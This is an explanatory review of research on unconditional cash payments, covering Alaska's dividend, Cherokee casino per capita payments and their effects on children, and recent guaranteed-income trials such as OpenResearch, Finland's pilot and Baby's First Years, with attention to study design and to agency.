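# What Unconditional Income Studies Show About Wellbeing, Work and Self-Government

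## What counts as unconditional income, and how can its effects be measured?

An unconditional cash transfer is money that a government, a tribe or a charity pays to people without requiring them to work, to spend it in a set way or to prove need after enrolment. In the United States, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since the early 1980s, and a number of American Indian tribes share casino profits among their members. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) also counts at least 122 temporary trials run by cities, charities and researchers between 2017 and 2025. Researchers have mostly studied whether the money makes people better off and whether they stop working, and have given less attention to whether it leaves people more or less in charge of their lives.

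Artificial intelligence has brought the subject back into politics. *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that early in 2026 a British minister called for a universal basic income to cushion job losses from AI. Several heads of AI companies have backed versions of the idea. *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income Security* (Mureithi, 2026), an article for an advocacy network, reports that by November Germany's chancellor was saying the question deserved serious consideration. The head of Germany's employment agency thinks AI could remove about 800,000 jobs there over 15 years, though perhaps about as many new ones will appear. How one should read the evidence on work depends on the reason for paying people. *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (Hoynes and Rothstein, 2019) points out that if machines have taken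 the jobs, it matters little that a payment leads people to work less, and one might even welcome it where the work paid badly. If the aim is to free people from benefits that penalise earning, the payment is meant to lead them to work more.

### Kinds of payment

Universal basic income, or UBI, is a regular payment to every individual in a population, whatever their income. Widerquist (2024) writes in *Universal Basic Income* that a proposal by the philosopher Bertrand Russell contained nearly all of the modern idea: regular cash payments to each person, with no means test and no work requirement. Russell also wanted the payment to be large enough to live on. Hoynes and Rothstein make this part of their definition, but others, among them the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, would count smaller payments too. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that the stricter version, at $12,000 a year for every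 American adult, would cost about $3 trillion a year, roughly three quarters of total federal spending in 2017.

A guaranteed income goes to a selected group, usually people on low incomes, and often for a limited time. Almost all the recent American trials are of this type. On average they paid $616 a month for about 18 months.

Alaska's Permanent Fund Dividend is a resource dividend, a payment from the income of a natural resource that a population owns in common. Rich and poor residents receive the same sum. Tribal per capita payments work similarly, in that each enrolled member gets an equal share of a tribe's business profits, usually from a casino. The economist Randall Akee notes that these payments closely resemble UBI, since tribes generally make them regardless of a member's job, income or children, and in most cases include members who live off the reservation. The U.S. Census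 Bureau's *Tribally Owned Casinos May Improve Economic Conditions on Reservations* lists them among the earliest and longest-running American examples of UBI, though they are universal only within the tribe. *Per cap numbers indicate faltering casino revenues*, in the Smoky Mountain News, describes members of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina as shareholders in the casino business. That is perhaps the better comparison, because the payment falls when profits do, as in 2023, when it fell 8.6%.

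Nobody knows how common these payments are, because tribes don't have to publish what they pay and many keep it confidential. By 2009, about 120 tribes had an approved plan for allocating casino revenue, which a tribe must have before it can pay members.

A negative income tax guarantees a minimum income but reduces the payment as the recipient earns more, so it is not fully unconditional. Economists tested it on about 8,700 Americans in the 1970s.

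### Two ways to discourage work, or one

The difference can be written in a line. A person with yearly earnings Y receives

B = max(G − T × Y, 0)

where G is the guarantee and T is the share of each dollar of earnings that the programme takes back. (Hoynes and Rothstein use a longer version to describe most existing benefits.) In a UBI, T is zero.

A woman who earns $16 an hour and works 1,000 hours a year makes $16,000. An unconditional $12,000 would raise her income to $28,000 if she kept the same hours. An hour off would still cost her $16, but she might work less because she could afford more free time. Economists call this the income effect.

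Under a negative income tax with the same $12,000 guarantee and a T of 50%, she receives $12,000 minus $8,000, which brings her total income to $20,000. She is still richer than she was without the programme, so the income effect applies. But if she works 250 fewer hours, she loses $4,000 in wages and gets $2,000 more from the programme, so each hour off costs her $8 instead of $16. The substitution effect is her response to that lower price.

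The unconditional payment could reduce work by as much as the negative income tax, or by more. It discourages work only by raising income, while the negative income tax also lowers the gain from earning more, but the unconditional payment gives this worker three times as much extra income. Theory doesn't settle the direction of the effect for everyone, since some recipients may spend the money on child care or transport that lets them take a job.

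Suppose the government funds the $12,000 payment with a flat 50% tax on earnings. The same woman now pays $8,000 in tax, receives $12,000 and ends up with $20,000, exactly as she did under the negative income tax, and she keeps $8 from each extra hour. The two policies are equivalent in accounting terms, provided the negative income tax keeps taxing earnings at the same rate above the point where the benefit runs out. Hoynes and Rothstein therefore argue that the effect on work depends on the transfer and the tax together. Trials funded with outside money measure only the effect of the transfer.

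### Finding out what would have happened otherwise

Researchers cannot observe the same person in the same year both with and without the money, so every research design in this field provides a substitute for the missing year.

A randomised trial compares people who receive the money with a control group. Researchers choose the recipients by lottery from those eligible, so the two groups should differ on average only in the money. OpenResearch, a nonprofit, ran one of the largest such trials in Illinois and Texas. It paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. The trial therefore measured the effect of an extra $950 a month.

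Chance can still mislead when groups are small. Corinth and Mayhew found 30 randomised trials with published employment results, and half of them gave money to 151 people or fewer. With 151 recipients, 175 people in the control group and about half of each group in work, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. With groups the size of OpenResearch's, the margin is under 4 points. Estimates from the 30 trials range from a 19-point fall in employment to a 20-point rise. Much of that spread is probably due to chance, since the estimates from the four largest trials are much closer together.

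A bigger sample does not fix attrition, the loss of participants before a study ends. For example, a study might compare 100 people who receive money with 100 who do not, with 50 people in each group employed at the end. If everyone in the first group answers the final survey but 20 jobless people in the second have lost touch, the survey shows 50% employment among recipients and 62.5% among the rest. The money then seems to have reduced employment by 12.5 percentage points when it had no effect. Average attrition was 37% in the 26 trials for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate it. A Los Angeles trial with 3,202 recipients lost 55% of its original sample. OpenResearch lost very few people, partly because it could use administrative records as well as surveys.

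Difference-in-differences adjusts for groups that start out unequal by comparing how much each group changes. Suppose employment rises from 50% to 56% among recipients and from 54% to 62% among non-recipients. Recipients gained 6 points and non-recipients gained 8, so the estimated effect is minus 2 points, whereas comparing only the final figures would give minus 6. Corinth and Mayhew used this method for trials whose own reports gave no usable estimate. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the money. Researchers can check whether the groups followed the same trend in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so.

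Outside trials, researchers look for a natural experiment, an event beyond people's control that affects some of them but not other, similar people. The best known in this field is the opening of the Eastern Cherokee casino. A study of children in twelve counties of western North Carolina, under way since 1992, included both Cherokee children and their non-Indian neighbours. When the casino opened, both groups lived near it, but only Cherokee families received the payments. Akee and his co-workers could therefore use the neighbours to allow for the effects of the casino itself, and he credits the remaining difference primarily to the cash. But Cherokee families may have gained better services as well as money, because the tribe has put half of the casino's profits into its own operations, according to *Eastern Cherokee gaming per capita payment was about $7K* (2012).

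Results can also depend on whether researchers follow the same people or only the same place. One study of 24 tribes in the Pacific Northwest found slightly higher poverty in 2010 than in 2000 as casino revenues grew, and its author blamed per capita payments for weakening the incentive to work. Akee objects that the change was too small to distinguish from zero. He adds that poorer members may have moved home for the new jobs and housing, which would raise a reservation's poverty rate without making anyone poorer.

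The effect of Alaska's dividend is harder to measure because the state pays nearly everybody, which leaves no similar group of unpaid Alaskans for comparison. Synthetic control instead compares Alaska with a weighted average of other states, chosen so that its employment tracked Alaska's before the dividend began. The average then serves as an estimate of what would have happened in Alaska without the dividend, and the gap between the two is the estimated effect. The method cannot separate the dividend's effect from that of anything else that happened only to Alaska in those years, such as a swing in the oil industry. To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, researchers apply the same method to states that paid no dividend and see how large their gaps are.

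### From a trial to a national policy

Even a flawless trial does not measure the full effect of a permanent national payment. The 30 randomised trials paid people for 19 months on average. Someone who knows the money will stop next spring has a reason to keep a job. But someone else might use the time to study, or to stay at home with a baby, because the chance will not come again. So a short trial could overstate or understate how much a permanent payment would reduce work. Corinth and Mayhew add that a lasting payment might change how much people invest in training and what they think of living without a job. All the trials also ran at least partly during the COVID-19 pandemic or soon after it, when jobs, prices and government benefits were unusual.

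The number of people paid also affects what a study can measure. If a city pays 1,000 residents, shops and landlords will hardly see a difference. If it pays everyone, spending rises and shops may hire, while rents may go up and employers may have to offer more for unpleasant work. An ordinary trial misses these economy-wide effects because recipients and the control group share the same shops and rents. Hoynes and Rothstein concluded in 2019 that the trials then running would do little to settle the main questions about UBI, and that existing estimates of how people respond to income and wages might predict more. That seems fair for work and cost, but too harsh for health or child development, where there is no comparable stock of estimates. The payments in Alaska and the tribes are long-lasting and go to everyone in the group, but it is harder to make a clean comparison with people who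 don't receive them.

### Who pays and who decides

The yearly amounts for the trials below are calculated from the totals and group sizes that Corinth and Mayhew list. The latest Cherokee figure is the sum of the two payments for 2018 reported in *Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians announces largest per capita payment* (2018).

| Programme | Amount per person per year | Duration | Who receives it | Who funds it | Who can change it |
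|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Cherokee per capita payment | About $4,000–$5,000 in the early years; $12,559 before tax in 2018 | Since the 1990s, no end date | Every enrolled member (a fund holds children's shares) | Half of casino profits | The Tribal Council, within an approved allocation plan |
| Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend | $1,000 in 2025; $1,200 in 2026 | Since the early 1980s, no end date | More than 600,000 eligible residents | The state's oil-financed investment fund | The state legislature, every year |
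| OpenResearch | $12,000 | 3 years, 2020–2023 | 1,000 people aged 21–40 on low incomes in Illinois and Texas | Money that OpenAI's Sam Altman raised, some of it his own | The organisers |
| Baby's First Years | $3,996 | 76 months, from 2018 | 400 low-income mothers of newborns in four cities | Charitable foundations | The organisers |
| BIG:LEAP, Los Angeles | $12,000 | 1 year, from 2022 | 3,202 low-income residents | The city | The city government |
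| SEED, Stockton, California | $6,000 | 2 years, 2019–2021 | 131 residents | Private donors | The organisers |

By 2018 the Cherokee payment had reached roughly the poverty line for a single adult, making it the closest on the list to a permanent income that a person could live on. Alaska's dividend is far smaller, and the legislature has set it in yearly budget negotiations since 2017, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). For 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900 and lawmakers approved $1,000, the smallest dividend ever after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The same fund pays for more than half of the state's operations, so a larger dividend leaves less money for public services. Since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years,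 according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The dividend for 2026, an election year, is $1,200, including a $200 energy payment, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

Agency is the power to make choices that take effect, and a payment can increase one kind of agency without affecting another. Personal agency is a person's power over their own life, such as the power to leave or turn down a bad job. Some philosophers defend UBI mainly because it could increase personal agency, and Hoynes and Rothstein describe the hope that decisions will "feel like choices rather than necessities." Civic agency is a citizen's power in politics, such as the power to vote, organise or stand for office. An Alaskan who votes against a legislator over the size of the dividend is using civic agency.

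A community has collective agency when it can make and enforce its own decisions through its own institutions. This is also called self-government or, in US policy toward tribes, self-determination. In March 2026 the Cherokee Tribal Council used this power when it voted to pay members a yearly share of revenue from the tribe's cannabis business, according to McKie's *Growing and growing* (2026). Members still have a personal choice, because they may waive the money under the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' *Qualla Enterprises Per Capita Summary* (2026). Collective and individual agency can also conflict. The tribe holds children's casino money in a trust fund and lets members aged 25 or older withdraw the whole balance, according to its *2026 EBCI Minors Trust Fund GenWell Program Summary* (2026), which limits what younger adults can do with the money. OpenResearch's recipients could spend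 their $12,000 a year as they liked but had no say in when it would stop.

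## What did casino payments do for Cherokee children?

In 1993, three years before the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened its casino, a research team based at Duke University began interviewing 1,420 children aged 9, 11 or 13 in the mountains of western North Carolina. The Great Smoky Mountains Study surveyed children's mental health and was not designed to test cash payments. Its own papers give a 1993 start and an area of eleven counties, though other accounts differ slightly. The team identified 450 American Indian children of those ages, and 349 joined. It drew the rest of the sample from school files, taking extra children at high risk of psychiatric problems and then weighting the results to match the region.

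Interviewers saw each child and a parent every year until the child was 16, then the young person alone at 19, 21, 25 and 30. *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022) includes interviews at 25 or 30 with 1,266 of the 1,381 surviving participants.

### The payments and the comparison groups

The casino opened in 1996, after the fourth round of interviews. The tribe paid half of the profits to its members twice a year and put the other half into health care, education, social services and drug abuse prevention. The tribe banked the children's shares, so a couple with four children got no more cash to spend from the payments than a couple with none.

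Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?*, estimated that the payments raised household income by about $3,500 a year in the first few years. That was about 15% of the $22,781 that American Indian households in the study had averaged before the casino. The payments grew with the business, and Copeland's team puts the longer-run average at $5,000 or more per person per year.

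American Indian families started out with incomes about $13,000 a year lower than those of their non-Indian neighbours, so researchers mostly rely on difference-in-differences rather than comparing the two groups directly.

The children's ages provide another comparison. Children who were 9 in 1993 lived at home with the payments for about six years before turning 18, those who were 11 for four years, and those who were 13 for two. If the money helped, the youngest cohort should have gained most, and the gap between cohorts should be wider among American Indian children than among their neighbours.

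Finally, the amount varied by household. About 59% of the American Indian children had two American Indian parents, so at $5,000 per adult their families received about $10,000 a year. Another 37% had one American Indian parent, and their families received about $5,000.

### Behaviour, school and arrests

Jane Costello and her colleagues published the study's first results on the payments in 2003. They grouped the American Indian children by whether their families had left poverty, stayed poor or never been poor. Among children whose families the payments lifted out of poverty, the average score for psychiatric symptoms fell from 4.28 to 2.90, about the level of children who had never been poor, according to a scoping review, *The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*. Scores stayed high among children whose families remained poor, according to *Cash transfer programs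 and young people's mental health*. The improvement was in behaviour and delinquency. Families that stayed poor after the payments began may have had other troubles too, so this comparison probably reflects more than the effect of the money.

Akee and colleagues avoided some of that by following the same children over time. Their preferred estimate pools all the data and compares children before and after payments began, American Indian children with non-Indian children, and the two younger cohorts with the oldest. They express effects as shares of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely children's scores are spread. Typically, about two thirds of children score within one standard deviation of the average. Behavioural symptoms fell by 23% of a standard deviation and emotional symptoms, meaning anxiety and depression, by 37%. The drop in behavioural symptoms grew from 14% of a standard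 deviation in the first round of interviews after payments began to 50% in the fourth.

Akee's team also built measures of personality from the parents' answers. Conscientiousness rose by about 0.21 standard deviations and agreeableness by 0.27. Neuroticism, a tendency to distress, rose by 0.26, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in emotional symptoms, and the team declined to call the rise good or bad. The children who started with the worst scores improved most. Some of that improvement may be because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average, since the model does not include a separate trend for neighbours who started with similarly bad scores.

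The payments most likely affected children's behaviour through their parents. Parents supervised their children more closely after the payments began, and the children reported enjoying more of the time they spent with their mothers. Fewer parents described their relationship with each other as poor. Parents did not work less and were no more likely to marry or divorce, so the payments seem to have changed how families got on rather than how much time they had. The estimated fall in arguments between parent and child, about six every three months, looks too large, since the average for the whole sample was 5.6.

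*Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2008) estimated the effect of four extra years of payments on schooling and crime by comparing the youngest cohort with the oldest. In the full sample, the probability of finishing high school by 19 rose by almost 15%, but the gain in total years of schooling was too small to distinguish from chance. Children whose families had been poor before the casino gained about 1.1 years of education by age 21, while those whose families had never been poor had no detectable gain. School attendance also rose by almost four days a quarter for the previously poor.

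American Indian teenagers had their own incentive to finish school, because tribal members who graduated could start collecting payments at 18, while dropouts had to wait until 21. Adults received the money without conditions, but for a 17-year-old this rule worked more like a reward for graduating, and Akee's team accepted that the high school result resembles the effect of a conditional payment. The rule does not easily explain why the youngest cohort did better than the oldest, since it applied to both, although the oldest children had less time to respond because they were about 17 when the payments began.

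According to state court arrest records, children in the youngest cohort were 22% less likely to have been arrested at 16 or 17. The effect was concentrated among boys and among children from previously poor homes. It disappeared at ages 18 to 21, perhaps because their parents had less control over them. In a separate test, the youngest cohort was also less likely to have committed any minor offence by 21, but that reduction came from children whose homes had never been poor. These conflicting results call for caution because the groups are small. Splitting about 350 American Indian children by cohort and then by earlier poverty leaves a few dozen in each group, so a handful of arrests can change the result.

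Costello's second main finding, published in 2010, was that by age 21, participants whose families had received the payments were less likely to have a psychiatric disorder, particularly an alcohol or cannabis disorder. The difference was largest in the youngest cohort.

### At 25 and 30

Copeland's team then added up the symptoms and problems that the same people reported as adults, at 25 or 30. A relative risk of 0.33 in the table means that people whose families had received payments reported a third as many symptoms as the neighbours, after adjusting for family background and the children's health before 1996. The interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If it includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

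| Outcome at 25 or 30 | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety symptoms | 0.33 | 0.25–0.44 |
| Depression symptoms | 0.51 | 0.42–0.62 |
| Cannabis symptoms | 0.47 | 0.27–0.82 |
| Alcohol symptoms | 0.97 | 0.52–1.81 |
| Physical health problems | 0.66 | 0.55–0.80 |
| Financial and employment problems | 0.78 | 0.67–0.89 |
| Risky or illegal behaviour | 0.57 | 0.46–0.72 |
| Problems in social relationships | 1.04 | 0.88–1.21 |

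These are very large effects for a payment that began when the participants were already 12 or older. In the raw figures, the neighbours reported an average of 1.94 anxiety symptoms and the American Indian participants 0.58. Before the casino, the two groups of children had been almost level, at 0.98 and 0.89. The benefit for alcohol at 21 had disappeared by 25 to 30, but the benefit for cannabis had lasted. Copeland and colleagues think the pattern follows the problems typical of each age, with bad behaviour in childhood, alcohol and drugs around 20, and emotional problems later. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and a study that measures many outcomes at many ages will show some shifting pattern.

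### The next generation

By the 2000s some of the children who had grown up with the payments were having children themselves. To study them, researchers moved from the original sample to state records for Jackson, Swain and Graham counties. The records do not show tribal membership, so the researchers counted American Indian mothers in those counties as Cherokee.

*Family cash transfers in childhood and birthing persons and birth outcomes* (Bustos, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined 6,805 births. For each extra year of payments during their own childhood, American Indian mothers were 0.15 years older when they gave birth, or about a year and a half older after ten years. They also had a lower body mass index (weight adjusted for height) before pregnancy. The study found no effect on premature birth or smoking during pregnancy.

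Bruckner, Bustos and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes*, linked birth records to the third-grade test results of about 4,300 children, 740 of them American Indian, between 2008 and 2017. Ten more years of payments during the mother's childhood were associated with scores 0.25 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.28 in reading, which they compare to half a year of extra learning.

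American Indian children's scores did not rise, but they were higher than their neighbours' trend would predict. In the maths model, non-Indian children whose mothers were ten years younger in 1996 scored about 0.41 standard deviations lower. The equivalent drop for American Indian children was about 0.16, and the difference of 0.25 is the estimated benefit. The gap in scores between the two groups narrowed but did not close.

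Whether the payments explain the smaller drop depends on why the neighbours' scores fell so steeply. Bruckner and colleagues point to declining scores nationally, but they measured each child against the North Carolina average for the same year, which should remove most of a general decline. Another possible reason is the mothers' age. A woman who was 8 in 1996 could have a child in third grade by 2017 only if she gave birth by about 21, so the mothers with the longest exposure in these data all had children young, and young mothers tend to have had less schooling and money. Early motherhood was also more common among American Indian women in the area, so it may have been less of a sign of disadvantage for them than for their neighbours, which alone could narrow the gap. When the researchers adjusted for the mother's age, education, marriage and smoking, the estimated benefit shrank by only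 about a fifth, which suggests that the payments may explain some of the difference. But the payments may also have affected some of those traits, so the adjustment doesn't show how much they explain.

### Weight gain and payment months

Not every outcome improved. Akee, Simeonova and colleagues (2010) found in *Does More Money Make You Fat?* that BMI rose by about one unit on average among adolescents whose families received the payments. The increase was largest where family income had been $20,000 to $30,000 before the casino, and it disappeared above about $40,000. Adolescents from the best-off homes grew almost 4 cm taller without a rise in BMI, while those from poorer homes gained weight but not height. About 65% of the American Indian youths were already overweight, compared with 39% of the others.

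Akee and Simeonova's team suspected that poorer families spent the money on more food and better-off families on better food, but had no data on what anyone ate. To test whether the shops in poorer areas explained the result, they compared families within the same county, and the result barely changed. Bustos, by contrast, found lower BMI among mothers. Some of those mothers were much younger when the payments started than anyone in the original study, which might explain the difference, though nobody has shown this.

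The timing of the payments may also be dangerous. Bruckner and colleagues cite research that found the same population's risk of accidental death rose in months of large casino payments. A tribe or state could pay the same yearly amount in monthly instalments, and Bruckner's team argues that anyone designing a transfer should consider how often it is paid as well as its size.

### Was it the cash?

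In this study, almost all the American Indian participants received the payments and almost no one else did, so anything else that changed for Cherokee families but not for their neighbours after 1996 could produce the same results. Copeland and colleagues discuss the main possibilities: the half of the profits that went to services, the money participants received as adults, the economic benefits of the casino, and a stronger community as a result of all three. They also note that despair was rising in economically distressed parts of Appalachia nearby. If the neighbours were getting worse, American Indian participants would look better by comparison even if the payments had done little for them.

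Tribal services are a weak explanation for the results up to age 16. Akee and colleagues found little sign of new tribal health or education programmes before the early 2000s, when the youngest cohort was already past 16. Big construction projects, including a gym and a diabetes centre, came in 2001 and 2002. Federal money for American Indians was falling in the 1990s. Children living off the reservation, who would presumably have used tribal services less, seem to have gained as much as those living on it. But the new clinics and programmes had been open for years by the time participants were 25 or 30, so this evidence does not rule out services as an explanation for the results in adulthood.

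Jobs can't easily explain the childhood results either. The casino became the region's largest employer, but it hired from both groups, and employment among parents in the study did not change much. The average family lived 32 miles from the casino, and accounting for distance did not weaken the estimates.

Among the participants as adults, the benefits rose with the number of years their family had received payments and the number of American Indian parents in the home. Anxiety symptoms were 22% lower for each additional year and 49% lower for each additional parent. Copeland's team argues that this pattern counts against better services, or the payments participants collected as adults, as the cause, because either should have benefited all American Indian participants alike.

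These calculations count every neighbour as having had zero years of payments and zero parents receiving them, so the slope mixes the gap between neighbours and recipients with any difference among the recipients themselves. If the length of payment made no difference, and American Indian participants in every cohort had a third as many anxiety symptoms as the neighbours, a single slope fitted through zero, two, four and six years would still show symptoms falling each year to about 0.78 times the previous level, which matches the published figure. For depression, the same calculation gives about 0.86, and the published figure is 0.87.

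So the slopes would look much the same whether or not longer payment helped more. A direct comparison of the three American Indian cohorts would be a better test. Copeland and colleagues made one but reported it only in the paper's supplement. Better support for an effect of payment duration comes from the earlier work on schooling and substance disorders, where the youngest cohort differed from the older ones.

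Even a clear difference between cohorts would leave two other explanations open. The first is the age at which the payments started, because the children who received them longest were also the youngest when they began. Akee and Simeonova's team concedes that the design cannot separate age from length of exposure. The second is the trust fund. Copeland's team argues that all the American Indian participants received the same money as adults. That is true of the twice-yearly payments, but the fund built up only from 1996. At $5,000 a year, a participant who turned 18 after six years of deposits would have had roughly $30,000, before tax and interest, compared with $10,000 for one who turned 18 after two. That extra money could improve someone's finances or mental health at 25 even if the payments to their parents had no effect. The same objection applies to the test scores, since the mothers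 with the longest exposure also had the largest funds.

Comparing families by their number of American Indian parents separates the effect of payments to the household from that of the child's trust fund, because a child's own share did not depend on that number. But Copeland and colleagues acknowledge that a home with two payments also has two parents. A family with a Cherokee mother and father receives twice as much as a Cherokee mother raising a child alone, and the child also has a second adult to earn, supervise and help. Comparing couples in which one partner is Cherokee with couples in which both are would hold the number of adults constant, but the two kinds of family would still differ in how closely they are tied to the tribe and its services.

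The evidence that the cash itself helped is strongest for behaviour and emotional health in adolescence, because researchers could compare the same children before and after the payments began, and other explanations had little time to take effect. It is weaker for the size of the benefits at age 30. Even the adolescent gains may not carry over to other programmes. Akee and colleagues stress that the payments were large, could be spent on anything and looked permanent to the families, and that any of these features might have been essential. Several recent trials offered money for only a few years and found no effect on children.

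## Did recent cash trials improve health, happiness and child development?

OpenResearch's trial in Texas and Illinois had larger groups and lower attrition than most American pilots, so its results on health are hard to dismiss. The organisers sent about 1.1 million letters to homes in 19 counties, offering "$50 per month or more" for three years. The letters did not mention the $1,000 payments, because people who hoped for them and missed out might have stopped answering surveys. Applicants had to be aged 21 to 40, with household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty line. The organisers excluded people who received federal disability benefits or lived in public housing, since the payments might have made them lose help they could not easily get back.

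The researchers enrolled 3,000 of 14,573 eligible applicants. About two thirds were women, more than half had children, and the average household income was about $29,900. In October 2020 the researchers sorted the participants into groups of three people with similar backgrounds and picked one at random from each group to receive $1,000 a month. The other two continued to receive $50 a month. The larger payments ran from November 2020 to October 2023 and were worth about 40% of recipients' earlier household income. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, report that 97% of participants answered the long interview in 2022 and 96% answered the one in 2023.

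### Gains that lasted a year

Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Income Affect Health?* that recipients felt less stressed and distressed than the control group in the first year. Their stress was lower by almost a tenth of a standard deviation, and they had much less trouble affording food. By the second year the gap in mental health had closed. In the third, recipients reported slightly more stress than the control group, though the difference could be due to chance, and they were no better able to meet their food needs. Vivalt and her co-workers found the same pattern in subjective wellbeing, meaning people's own ratings of how their lives are going, which was higher among recipients in year one but back at the control group's level in years two and three.

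Miller's team also combined the three years into a single estimate, which is precise enough to rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations. They had decided in advance to give the third year half the weight in the monthly surveys and the first year a fifth, so the combined estimate mostly confirms that the early gains did not last.

Physical health did not improve in any year. Blood tests on 1,206 participants showed no improvement in blood sugar, cholesterol or signs of inflammation. The samples were taken between the last month of payments and four months afterwards, which is late, but most of these measures change slowly. Too few people died to tell whether the payments reduced mortality; the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a 79% fall.

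Recipients did use more medical care. They spent about $20 a month more on it, were more likely to see a dentist, and were 2.5 percentage points more likely to visit an emergency department in a given year. More hospital visits could mean that people were getting old problems treated, or that they were no healthier but could now afford to go. In a shorter trial in Chelsea, Massachusetts, which paid $400 a month during the pandemic, recipients instead went to hospital less, especially for problems with alcohol and drugs.

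Before the trial, participants who earned more were healthier. Miller and colleagues calculated how much an extra $11,400 a year would improve someone's health if income caused all of that difference, and the trial's results fell well short of that improvement. Much of the usual link between money and health among adults like these must therefore have other causes, such as illness that keeps people from earning, or must take longer than three years to appear.

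It is less clear why the first-year gains faded. Recipients spent more on rent and took on larger debt payments without becoming much wealthier, and they may have worried about the payments ending. That worry would explain the third year better than the second, when at least a year of payments remained. People may also have got used to the money. Part of the early gain may have come from the pandemic, since a cash cushion mattered most in the first year.

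Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, in *Design for "The causal effects of basic income"*, planned to measure self-determination as well as happiness. OpenResearch's summary, *Unconditional Cash Study* (2024), concludes that recipients had more agency to make decisions that suited their lives, such as moving to a different neighbourhood or being choosier about jobs. But the added choice was mainly over housing, spending and time. Vivalt's team found that the quality of recipients' jobs did not improve, and that although recipients took more interest in starting a business, they were no more likely to start one.

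### Finland and Germany

In 2017 Finland began paying 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month for two years in place of their usual benefits. The amount was similar, but recipients no longer had to look for work to get it, and they kept it if they found a job. Finland's social insurance agency surveyed people by telephone near the end of 2018. The 586 recipients who answered rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 among 1,047 people in the comparison group. Recipients also reported less depression and more confidence that they could influence their own lives.

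This evidence is weaker than OpenResearch's. Fewer than a third of the recipients answered, and only about a fifth of the people approached in the comparison group did. Nobody had asked either group the same questions beforehand, so the difference may partly reflect who was willing to talk. If the gain is real, extra money can't explain much of it, because most recipients got little extra. Relief from rules and paperwork is a more likely cause. OpenResearch could not have found that effect, since its payments came on top of people's existing benefits.

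Germany's pilot gave about 120 people €1,200 a month for three years, from 2021 to 2024, and compared them with some 1,500 others. The nonprofit Mein Grundeinkommen ran it with researchers at the German Institute for Economic Research. All participants lived alone, were aged 21 to 40, and had middling incomes of €1,100 to €2,600 a month after tax. Recipients ended up with better mental health and higher life satisfaction than the comparison group. They also felt more in control of how they lived, even though most kept the same kind of working life.

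The German study had so few recipients that a simple comparison has a margin of error of nearly 0.2 standard deviations, so a gain the size of OpenResearch's first-year fall in stress would have been too small to detect. The German effects were therefore probably a good deal larger than that. One possible reason is that the German participants, who were not poor and had no children to support, could save much of the money, while Americans on low incomes had to spend nearly all of theirs. Savings may give people a greater sense of control than spending more on rent does.

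Research on Swedish lottery winners offers some support for that idea. When the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed winners 5 to 22 years after the draw, those with large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than those with small ones. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. The satisfaction may have lasted because winners could keep the money. But lottery studies of health have had mixed results. Miller and colleagues cite a Swedish study that found no effect on mortality but less use of some psychiatric drugs, a British one that found no effect on physical or mental health, and one from Singapore in which winners rated their health better.

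### Baby's First Years

Unlike these trials, Baby's First Years was mainly about children, and it began at birth. Between May 2018 and June 2019, its researchers recruited 1,000 mothers from 12 maternity wards in New York, New Orleans, Omaha and the Twin Cities of Minnesota. All had household incomes below the poverty line in the previous year. The mothers were 27 on average; about 41% were Hispanic and 40% Black. A computer assigned 400 of them to receive $333 a month and 600 to receive $20, on a debit card labelled "4MyBaby". The organisers promised the money for 40 months and later extended it twice, to 76 months.

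The researchers expected money to help child development in two ways. Parents might buy more books and better food and spend more time with the child, or they might be less stressed and so calmer and warmer at home. Magnuson, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing*, followed the families at about 12, 24 and 36 months. Mothers with the larger payments spent more money on books and toys and more time reading and telling stories. But their stress, mental health and family relationships were no better than those of the other mothers, and they reported as much hardship.

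The next round included 891 children or their mothers, when the children were about four. Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development*, had named four main outcomes in advance. To test vocabulary, an examiner said a word and the child pointed to one of four pictures. To test executive function, the ability to hold and switch between rules, the child sorted pictures by shape and then by colour. Mothers answered questions about their children's anxiety, aggression and attention, and an electrode cap recorded fast electrical activity in the child's brain.

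The two groups did not differ detectably on any of the four outcomes, or on early reading skills, a puzzle test or diagnoses of conditions such as speech delay. The researchers had predicted a direction for six results, but only two leaned the way they expected. In one of many extra checks, more children in the higher-payment group had worrying levels of anxiety and depression, but a single result like this may well be due to chance.

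Attrition was modest but uneven. About 95% of eligible families with the larger payment took part, compared with 88% of the others, and the researchers could not fully correct for this because vocabulary can't be tested at birth. Reweighting the sample and estimating missing answers did not change the conclusion.

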